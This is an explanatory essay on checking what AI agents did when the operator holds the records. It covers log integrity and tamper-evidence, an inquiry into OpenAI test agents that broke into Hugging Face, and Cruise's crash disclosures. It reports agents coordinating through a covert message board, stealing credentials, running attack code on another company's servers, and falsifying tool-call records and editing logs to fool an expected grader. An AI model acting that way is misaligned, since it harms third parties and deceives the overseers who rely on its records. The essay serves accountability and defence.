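# Verifying what AI agents did when the operator under investigation holds the records

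## Why an operator's own records are weak evidence

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file or sending an email, and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle documents, often with nobody watching each step. When an agent does harm, an investigator from outside the company may have to find out what happened. The investigator may be a regulator, a court's expert, an auditor or a researcher invited by the company, and usually starts from logs. In most deployments the operator, meaning the organisation that ran the agent, produced those logs, stores them and decides what to hand over. The operator may also be the party under investigation.

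In a hypothetical case, a consultancy runs an agent that prepares documents for its clients. At 14:07 the agent emails a client's confidential takeover bid to a rival bidder. The client complains, a regulator asks for the agent's log, and the consultancy supplies a file with three entries: the agent opened the client's folder at 14:02, read the bid at 14:05, and saved a summary at 14:11. The file has no record of the email, and nothing about it looks wrong.

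### Who could have recorded the email

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as the email tool with a recipient and an attachment. The software around the model, called the harness, reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to a list of messages. It then sends the whole list back to the model, which produces the next step. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is done or the harness reaches its step limit. The final list of prompts, model output, tool calls and results is the transcript.

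An agent's harness both carries out its actions and logs them. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes logging every step among its functions. The software that sends an email therefore also determines whether the log records it. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) objects to this arrangement, in which the party that produces the log is also the party whose activity it describes. Current guidance leaves the arrangement in place. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the agent's developer responsible for building the logs and whoever deploys the agent responsible for configuring them, including protecting them against tampering. This is sensible, but tamper protection controlled by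 the operator gives little assurance to an investigator who doubts the operator.

Other parties handle the email or the computation behind it, and each could keep a record of its own.

| Party | What it handles | What it could record of the 14:07 email |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Every message and tool call | The tool call, with recipient and attachment |
| Model provider, the company that serves the model | Prompts and the model's replies | That the model requested the email, though not that it left |
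| Cloud host, the owner of rented machines | Computers and network connections | A connection to a mail server at 14:07, usually without the contents |
| Gateway, a checkpoint for outgoing traffic | Messages on their way out | Account, recipient, time and perhaps a fingerprint of the attachment |
| Outside service, here the rival's mail server | Whatever arrives | The email itself |

A party or device on this list is an independent witness if it keeps its record outside the operator's control. The mail gateway is a borderline case. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it, and counts a mail gateway as independent if a different team runs it. That works when the regulator doubts only the agent and the team responsible for it. If the regulator doubts the consultancy as a whole, a gateway run by the consultancy's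 IT department provides much weaker evidence, because both teams answer to the same management.

Financial auditors ranked evidence in a similar way long before agents existed. The PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, sets its evidence standard in *AS 1105*. Under that standard, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives through someone else. If the company passes on an outside document that it received electronically, the auditor has to test whether the company modified it, or test the company's controls over it. For the regulator in the invented case, a delivery log straight from the rival's mail provider is therefore stronger evidence than the consultancy's copy of the same log.

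### What to ask of a record

Whether a log can be trusted depends on five questions, which can have different answers. Does it come from its stated source (authenticity)? Has anyone changed it since the harness wrote it (integrity)? Does it contain every relevant event (completeness)? Are its entries true? Do they identify who acted?

Suppose the consultancy's harness produced the file and nobody has changed it since. The log is then authentic and has integrity, and all three of its entries may be true, but it is missing the entry that matters. Or suppose the file has a fourth entry, "14:07 sent summary to client". The log is still authentic and unaltered, and it now has an entry for every event, but the fourth entry is false.

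Archivists draw some of these distinctions too, in slightly different terms. *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002), from the digital preservation research project InterPARES, bases a record's authenticity on its identity and integrity. Ohio State University Libraries' *Trustworthy Electronic Records* adds reliability, which requires a full and accurate account of the facts. Both include completeness in integrity, which can mislead an investigator, because an archivist who calls a letter complete means that none of its pages are missing, while the regulator needs to know whether whole letters are missing from the file.

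Auditors test for each kind of error differently. *AS 1105* distinguishes occurrence, meaning that recorded transactions took place, from completeness, meaning that all transactions are in the accounts. To test occurrence, an auditor can start from an entry in the books and look for outside evidence of it. To test completeness, Zhao notes, auditors start from independent sources, such as confirmations from third parties, and trace them into the books. A regulator with only the consultancy's log has no independent source from which to start the completeness test.

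Outside evidence may also not identify the sender. The rival's mail server can show that a message arrived from the consultancy's address, but if the agent shares that address with an employee, either of them could have sent it. Zhao describes the same problem with a gateway that can identify only a shared account, where the record establishes that an email went out but not who sent it.

An operator's logs still have some value as evidence. InterPARES notes that archival theory and the law both presume that records an organisation relies on in its ordinary business are authentic, although electronic records need further support because people and systems can easily alter them. An entry that damages the operator is also more credible than one that clears it. If the consultancy's log had contained the email, the regulator would have had little reason to doubt the entry. The log is weakest as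 evidence that something did not happen, which is usually what an operator under investigation wants to prove.

### Dishonesty, faults and tampering by the agent

Once the regulator has the email from the rival, it has to work out why the log lacks it. Three very different explanations could explain the same three entries.

Somebody at the consultancy may have deleted the line after the complaint arrived. Figuera warns more generally that an operator with the wrong incentives can rewrite an agent's traces before anyone else sees them.

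The harness may also have failed to write the line. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SWE-agent had lost tool calls, for this reason or because it rejected an argument, in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. Because the harness refused these calls, the records are missing actions the model attempted rather than actions it carried out. The omissions were not meant to mislead anyone, and the saved records looked complete.

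Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents, sometimes opened a file and returned its contents without the audit log reflecting the access. The security researcher Zack Korman noticed this on 4 July 2025 and described it in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that the audit events for files in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document store, had incomplete contents. An authentic entry could therefore lack the detail an investigator needs. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* adds that Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 August 2025 and reportedly chose not to notify customers. A customer who later searched older records for a leak would have had no warning that the log might omit file accesses. Microsoft, the supplier, was responsible for the log, so the case also shows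 that a record from outside the operator can be wrong.

The remaining explanation is that the agent interfered with its own record. Agents have done this, at least crudely. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined transcripts from OpenAI agents involved in a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and found that agents had modified some action logs within their reach. The transcripts did not come from those logs, so the edits did not remove the investigators' main evidence. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an article for the evaluation organisation METR, Rein (2026) judges that current AI systems are still relatively bad at concealment and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning traces. But Rein recommends that operators treat an agent's transcript as untrusted input and the systems that record it as security-critical. That seems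 right, because what evidence survived depended partly on which files the agents could reach.

An operator can protect a log from its agent by storing the log where the agent has no access, and it can find faults in a harness by testing, but neither step prevents the operator from misleading an investigator.

### What hashes, signatures and timestamps add

Operators often answer such doubts with cryptography. The tools are sound, and the difficulty lies in what they cover.

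A hash is a short fingerprint that a public procedure computes from data. If one character of the data changes, the hash comes out completely different, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash or work back from the hash to the file. A hash chain applies this to a log by placing in each entry the hash of the entry before it. The consultancy's log would look like this, with invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer):

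| Entry | Text | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 opened client's folder | none | a41c |
| 2 | 14:05 read the bid | a41c | 7e09 |
| 3 | 14:11 saved a summary | 7e09 | d3b8 |

If someone changes entry 2 to "read the agenda", its hash becomes, say, 52f6. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7e09, and the mismatch exposes the edit. But a person who controls the whole file can put 52f6 into entry 3 and compute a new final hash, and the chain will then verify. A computer can easily do this for millions of entries. Removing entries from the end is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

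A digital signature lets the regulator confirm that a file came from someone with the consultancy's secret key. The signer uses this key to compute a code for a particular document and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the code fits the document and was made with the secret key. But the consultancy can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original.

To get a trusted timestamp, the consultancy sends the final hash, d3b8, to an outside timestamping authority at 14:12. The authority attaches the time, signs the pair and returns it, without seeing the log. A hash that an outside party holds from a known time is an anchor for the log. Larger systems use Merkle trees, which let one short hash stand for a great many entries. If the consultancy later rewrites any of the three entries, the final hash will no longer be d3b8, and the regulator can see the difference.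 The regulator now has to trust the authority's clock and key. An operator that anchors its log once a week also has up to a week to rewrite new entries before they are anchored.

Anchoring forces a dishonest operator to act sooner. If the consultancy anchors its log every few minutes, it cannot wait for a complaint and then delete the email. It would have to leave the email out almost at once, before it knew that anyone would ask. An anchor does not help if the harness never wrote the line, because the chain, signature and timestamp all verify on a log without the email. Dai and colleagues note that a seal of this kind shows that a record has not changed, but not that its contents were true. Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that sealing the operator's own entries cannot establish that they are complete. Attestation, in which protected hardware signs a statement of which program is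 running, is meant to extend the check to the harness itself. For an event that the harness left out, though, the regulator mostly needs a record from somebody else.

### How many outside witnesses there are

Whether such a record exists depends heavily on how the operator obtains and runs its model.

Many operators rent a model from an outside provider. The provider receives every prompt and generates every reply, including the request to send the email, and may keep a copy. Dai and colleagues compared a provider's stored copies with a ledger they kept outside the harness, and the two matched byte for byte. However, the provider cannot see whether the harness carried out a request, and its copy helps only if it still exists when the investigator asks for it. Whether a provider has any records depends on where the model runs, even if the agent runs elsewhere. Pirch and colleagues describe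 OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, as running on its user's own machine, but it still leaves a provider with records when it calls a rented model.

An operator can instead download a model's weights, the numbers that define it, and run them on machines it controls. The model's provider then has no record of what the agent did. If the operator rents the machines, the cloud host is still an outside source, but it will usually have more information about the agent's connections than about what was sent over them. The investigator can still examine the same model, because anyone can download the weights.

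Verification is hardest when a developer runs its own unreleased model in its own data centre. The operator, model provider and host are then one company, and no outsider has a copy of the model. If the agent acts only on the developer's internal systems, no outside service has records of its actions either. If it reaches another company's systems, that company may hold the only records the developer did not write. In the Hugging Face case, METR (2026) investigated agents that OpenAI was running on its own systems and that did reach an outside company. Much of what METR could establish still depended on the access OpenAI gave it.

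## The inquiry into OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the agents had done and why. OpenAI supplied almost all of their evidence, so the inquiry shows roughly how much an investigator can establish from the records of an operator that cooperates.

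### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a known flaw. In each task, the agent must use a specific flaw to retrieve a "flag", secret data that proves it got in. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. Many of the tasks had no solution. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

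Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Their sandboxes could fetch software from an internal package store, a product called Artifactory, and the agents discovered that they could leave one another messages there in directory names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

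The agents reached the internet through the package store. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next day an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. By then, according to OpenAI, they had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

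At first neither company knew whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by autonomous agents running on an unknown model. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's research systems led its staff to a storage account that the agents had been using at another company, where the files included Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI reported the credentials the next day, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same storage account. Identifying the attacker required both Hugging Face's logs of the break-in and OpenAI's records showing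 that its agents held stolen credentials.

### The terms of the inquiry

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to admit Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR under contract. They planned to stay two days, and OpenAI invited them back for two more visits in August. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

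OpenAI set the period under investigation. By its account, a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, the start of the period, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July, the end. The agreement did not cover checking whether earlier agents had gained the same access. It also left out two stretches of misbehaviour that OpenAI itself has described. Agents had used improvised message boards during training since May, and after 13 July they broke further into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

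The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six closely follow a proposal METR had published shortly before on what an outside inquiry should examine after an AI system misbehaves. The agreement left out three topics from that proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The inquiry could therefore establish a good deal about the agents but very little about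 whether OpenAI had been careful, which a court or regulator would also want to know.

The investigators had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems. They asked for datasets, which OpenAI's staff assembled, and nine OpenAI researchers answered questions. The investigators also could not run the main model, so they could not put it back into a recorded situation to see whether it would do the same thing again. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

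OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish thirty word for word, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The published report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This helps readers, who cannot see what was removed, by giving them the investigators' judgment of whether it mattered.

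### Which transcripts the investigators saw

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and some 150,000 entries from the message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a much fuller copy of the board. OpenAI's staff had chosen the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address or the vulnerabilities the agents exploited. Searching this way is sensible when responding to a break-in, but it gives an outside investigator a poor sample because it favours events the operator already understands.

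On the second visit, METR measured how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find who had written only three of those in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

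There is no reason to think OpenAI hid the remainder deliberately, and its own larger test confirmed the investigators' complaint. But the investigators had proposed a broader set of data on 3 August, and OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing transcripts because assembling the full record would take much longer. METR accepted this on condition that it could describe the gap. OpenAI later assembled a better set and invited the investigators back.

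This third visit, on 15 and 16 August, produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and brought the total to about 1,300. This time OpenAI took every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address followed by "zz", the letters with which the agents began their messages. The rule is simple and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what was important, but it misses agents that took part in the attack without ever accessing the main board.

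The larger set changed the findings. The investigators didn't discover until their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If they had stopped after the second visit, their report would have lacked the finding that bears most directly on how far anyone can trust such records.

The investigators also had to sort the board. OpenAI's copy of that part of the store contained about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz", and most of these were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. The investigators reconstructed more than 70,000 separate messages and files from them. They examined the other 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

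### How complete and how precise the evidence was

To test the larger set, the investigators drew another 100 random messages from the board, leaving out files, and had an AI system search every transcript for the moment at which an agent wrote each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more it found the agent but not the action. In some of these cases the transcript ended too early, and in others a reset had returned the agent's computer to an earlier state and wiped the record of what it had just done. One message remained unexplained. (METR's table of these results adds up to 101, a slip that makes no practical difference.)

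METR drew two estimates from this test, which are easy to confuse.

| Estimate | What it measures | Result in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Well over 95% | Share of board activity that came from agents in the transcript set | 99 of 100 messages |
| A bit over 90% | Share of board activity that the transcripts actually record | 93 of 100 messages |

Both figures are rough because the sample was only 100. With one untraced message, the true share of untraced messages could still be close to 5%, and with seven unrecorded actions, the true share of unrecorded actions could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. A separate calculation of how much activity the resets had wiped gave 3–4%, which is within the second range.

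The more serious limitation is that both percentages cover only activity on the main board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting on the board would not lower either percentage. Agents also communicated through other parts of Artifactory, outside websites and Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory. The investigators found this plausible but did not check it carefully. They had no figure for channels outside Artifactory, only an impression from the transcripts that little communication had gone through them.

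This is the auditor's completeness test, with the message board as the outside source. The agents had written the board and a different system had stored it, so it was separate enough from the transcripts for the test to be good at catching accidental gaps and careless selection. The test had already caught a large gap. But OpenAI held both records, and the test would not detect an operator removing an agent's messages from the board and its transcript from the set.

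The investigators also had difficulty establishing when each action happened. The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these within the available time and computing power. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for instance by checking the date on its computer, and spaced the steps in between evenly. To check the method, they hid a known time and predicted it from the known times around it. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes of the true time, and the worst error was about nine hours. These trials somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster together.

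The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times they had read directly from transcripts were right to within seconds, and the ten they had estimated were right to within minutes. That is accurate enough to put several days of events in order. If a case depended on whether an agent acted just before or after a warning, an investigator would want the exact time, preferably from somebody other than the operator.

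### Records that the agents falsified

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified tool-call records to show a command or result that did not match what took place. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool an automatic scorer that they expected to read the transcripts and disqualify cheats, but OpenAI was not using such a scorer. All the falsifications the investigators found were small trials that were easy to spot. Their search missed some known cases, so the true number is probably higher.

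These falsifications got into the transcripts, unlike the agents' edits to the logs they could reach. The harness recorded a false result exactly as it received it, so nobody had to alter a file afterwards. A hash or signature on such a transcript would verify even though some of its entries are untrue.

The investigators could find these cases because preparing the deception left visible steps in the transcript. They looked for larger or subtler falsifications and found none. They concede that a successful one might leave no trace, but argue that they would then also have expected to see intermediate attempts. This argument is reasonable but fairly indirect. Another company's logs can resolve the question only where the agent acted on that company's systems.

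OpenAI gives a different impression in its own report. It acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their records, but writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The two accounts can both be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record from the one it gave the investigators, or if OpenAI was describing different attempts. METR, however, supposed that a scorer would have read transcripts like those it had. Both organisations published on 26 August, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, so it had no chance to ask about the difference. METR's finding deserves more weight than a general assurance because METR counted particular transcripts and described examples.

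### A late copy and a missing week

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the end of the period under investigation. In the meantime, agents gained administrator rights on the cluster that ran Artifactory, as OpenAI disclosed at the Black Hat security conference in August. By 19 July at the latest, they could probably have edited or deleted messages from the week before.

METR thinks it unlikely that the agents deleted messages to any important extent. In the transcripts, agents sometimes tried to delete messages but never visibly succeeded, and they had little reason to. But the investigators had no transcripts from the later break-in, so they could not check for deletions on the days when deleting had become easiest. If OpenAI had given an outsider a hash of the message board on 13 July, anyone could have checked the later copy against it.

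The records from before 7 July are even sparser. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July, after agents had overloaded and compromised the system. METR reports, based on OpenAI's account, that the switch erased every message on the earlier board. The investigators saw only one transcript from the ten days before the switch, and OpenAI attested that they were missing no critical steps.

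OpenAI's technical report casts some doubt on whether those messages are gone. According to the report, OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. The report also gives times to the minute for messages that agents left for one another in May and June, so OpenAI evidently still has some record of them. Perhaps the new system started empty and OpenAI kept the old disks. If so, the old messages may still exist, and an investigator who could demand the disks would not have to accept OpenAI's assurance about those ten days.

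### A model under investigation as the reader

Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days. The investigators gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked passages by hand, but they write that they had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent.

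METR reports that one analysis agent overlooked much of the data behind an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One analysis agent did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators noticed no outright lies in Sol's analysis but are not confident they would have caught one.

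The weakness matters most for findings that something hardly ever happened. When Sol reported that an agent had done something, a person could check the transcript, but a finding that something was rare depends on Sol having missed very little. The report contains several such findings, including that agents rarely reasoned about escaping human notice and that only three to six of them considered alerting a person to the misbehaviour. None alerted anyone. These conclusions may well be right, but the same method is known to have missed falsified tool calls.

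Hugging Face analyzed its logs with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, running on its own machines, because commercial models refused to process the attack commands in the logs. If OpenAI had allowed it, a similar model unrelated to Sol could have read a random sample of the transcripts, and people could then have looked where its results differed from Sol's.

### Records that OpenAI did not write

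Hugging Face had logged the intruders' actions before it knew whose agents they were. In its first notice, it reported more than 17,000 recorded events. On 27 July, a month before OpenAI's technical report, it published its own timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which gives examples of the commands and describes how the agents moved through the company's systems. The accompanying replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, covers 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July.

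The two companies' records agree on the broad course of events. Activity in Hugging Face's replay surges on its third day, 11 July, the same day traffic on the agents' message board peaked. Hugging Face reports cutting off access on 13 July, and the investigators could see agents in the transcripts finding that their credentials no longer worked. To produce this agreement by editing its own files, OpenAI would have had to know what Hugging Face had logged.

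The details match less well. Hugging Face's replay starts at 02:28 on 9 July, in a sandbox that a third party had rented from the cloud company Modal and that the agents later used to stage the attack. OpenAI dates the first code the agents ran in that sandbox to 08:30, six hours later. Hugging Face may have counted earlier probing that OpenAI did not. The accounts also differ on the credentials that an agent found on 10 July. METR mentions two working ones and OpenAI fourteen. Neither discrepancy affects the main story, but a court's expert would want to resolve such differences from the raw logs, and Hugging Face can say which credentials were valid.

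More outside evidence appeared on 25 September in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. The founders of a start-up had learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product. While looking into this, they found that the agents had stored code in chains of shortened web links, each containing one fragment and the address of the next. Together with other researchers, they followed the chains and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what it had found itself, but it had not known about the links, which had been public for more than two months.

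*Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, examines more than 500 items that the agents had placed in public repositories. These items allow a better test of whether OpenAI's transcripts are complete than the message board did, because an investigator can pick a piece of code that OpenAI never held and search the transcripts for the agent that wrote it. If that agent is missing, OpenAI needs to explain why.

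Outside records are much less useful for establishing motive. HiddenLayer concludes that the agents were after the solution to the test, and OpenAI similarly describes an attempt to find or steal answers. METR analysed the agents' reasoning and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents were already confident that their task had no solution, which supports METR's conclusion. But OpenAI holds the reasoning on which this evidence rests and allowed thirty passages of it to be published, so outsiders can hardly check it.

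### What depends on OpenAI's word

The evidence for the main claims about the incident varies a great deal in origin.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face's logs, leftover code on public websites and OpenAI's transcripts |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | The investigators' count, from transcripts that OpenAI supplied |
| The transcripts were unredacted | OpenAI's word, though the investigators noticed no redactions |
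| Nothing critical is missing between 26 June and 6 July | OpenAI's word, and one transcript |
| OpenAI never meant to release the main model | OpenAI's word |
| The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data | OpenAI's report |
| OpenAI's new monitoring would have caught the agents over a day before the breach | OpenAI's report |

OpenAI had CrowdStrike, a security company, validate key findings of its investigation. CrowdStrike was one of the experts retained to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers, so its validation offers less assurance than an independent check would.

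OpenAI's report also contains admissions that reflect badly on the company. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the system, and two days later the tests resumed. OpenAI had little to gain by inventing these admissions, so they are easier to believe than the claims about customer data and new monitoring, which suit the company and fell outside the inquiry's terms.

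### How independent the inquiry was

There are good reasons not to call the inquiry independent. OpenAI chose the dates, had to agree to the questions, assembled the data and could redact anything non-public. It also commented on successive drafts, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR needs good relations with AI companies to do its work. It acknowledges in a footnote that it knew its report "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and that this affected its judgment while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions.

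METR deserves credit for that admission, but readers cannot tell which sentences became milder because of the pressure. The same pressure would return in every later inquiry, since another company could always refuse access.

METR replies that it stands by its substantive conclusions, and that OpenAI was forthcoming and supplied more data when asked. It considers the exercise an excellent precedent. The published report partly supports this defence. It sets out the terms, lists what the investigators could not verify, and reports the falsified transcripts, which OpenAI plays down in its own account. Three people with more than a thousand transcripts and the agents' raw reasoning could also answer questions that evidence from Hugging Face could not have settled, such as why the agents joined the attack.

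The inquiry is a weaker precedent for cases in which the operator has more to hide. OpenAI had already admitted that its agents were responsible, and none of the seven questions was about whether it was at fault. Even so, the first selection of transcripts left out most of the relevant activity, and the investigators had no power to demand the rest. The original arrangement was for two days. On the third visit, which OpenAI had offered, the investigators learned that agents had falsified records.

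## Crash investigations of Cruise and Tesla driving systems

A driving system is also an automated agent, and after a crash the company behind it usually holds the most detailed record. Regulators, courts and prosecutors have already dealt with this problem, using legal powers that METR lacked at OpenAI. In San Francisco, Cruise had a full recording of a crash but gave regulators accounts that left out the worst part. In Florida, Tesla said it did not have crash data that one of its cars had sent to its servers within moments of the collision.

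### What Cruise's car recorded

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. The taxi braked, hit the woman and stopped. Then it pulled forward about 20 feet to get out of traffic, dragging her underneath.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told the authorities. Cruise (2024) published the firm's report, which is the fullest account of the case. The firm had unlimited access to Cruise's staff and files, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It did not interview the regulators, although the main dispute was about what they had seen.

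In a blog post on the findings, Cruise said the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It could have driven on for up to 100 feet. According to Luu's notes on the firm's timeline, it stopped early because one wheel was spinning on the woman's leg, which the car classified as a faulty wheel-speed sensor.

The car transmitted its recording in stages, and Cruise's staff edited it into other versions. The two regulators that mattered most were the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle safety nationally, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's permit.

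| Video | When Cruise had it | What it shows | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 seconds | 9:32 pm | Both collisions, but not the dragging | San Francisco police, that night |
| 21 seconds | 10:04 pm | The same clip slowed down, ending about when the taxi hits her | Journalists, on a shared screen |
| 12 seconds | 3:21 am | An excerpt ending before the taxi hits her | Probably nobody outside Cruise |
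| 45 seconds | 2:14 am, though staff had no notice of it until 6:28 am | Everything, including the dragging | NHTSA on 3 October and the DMV on 13 October, as a file |

The police could have impounded the car, but they let Cruise take it away in exchange for the 14-second clip, giving up the original source for a copy that ended too early. Cruise was probably not trying to trick them. Although a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew about the dragging that night.

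That changed at 3:45 am, when Matt Wood, an engineering director, told colleagues that the car had moved one or two car lengths after the collision. More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise's first meetings with officials later that morning.

### What Cruise showed and told the regulators

Cruise's staff planned to play the full video at each meeting, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. At the meeting with NHTSA, Wood's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. At least two participants recalled that he also paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody mentioned the dragging, although a company lawyer preparing for the meeting had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly".

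NHTSA asked for the file, and Cruise sent it at 1:40 pm. An hour later, Cruise filed a mandatory written report. The report had to describe events before, during and after the crash, but it left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted it didn't know about the dragging, but the lawyers who were sent the draft for approval did. A second report, due ten days after the crash, also left out the dragging.

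The DMV saw a presentation on 3 October but did not receive the video file. Its officials recalled a video that ended when the car first stopped, while most of the Cruise staff present recalled the full 45 seconds being played. Cruise's security analysts examined Wood's computer and found that it held the full video and had shared its screen for more than 20 minutes, but they could not determine which version he had played. Quinn Emanuel concluded that he probably played the full video, but that connection problems may well have kept the DMV from seeing the end. If the DMV had recorded the call, the recording would have shown what its officials saw.

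On 10 October the DMV asked for a full recording from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed the DMV a nine-minute compilation from six cameras, which left out the lower front views that showed the dragging most clearly. The DMV officials insisted on the 45-second version, and Cruise uploaded it that day. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the second movement. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

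The city's transport agency, police and fire department watched the video without interruptions on the afternoon of 3 October and, according to Luu, asked about the dragging unprompted. Cruise could not have kept the car's movement after the impact secret for long. One of its engineers had pointed out that morning that anyone with the early footage could compare the point of impact with bystanders' videos of where the car ended up. Cruise's press staff still kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her.

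### What the investigators concluded about Cruise

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It wrote that the evidence reviewed so far did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators.

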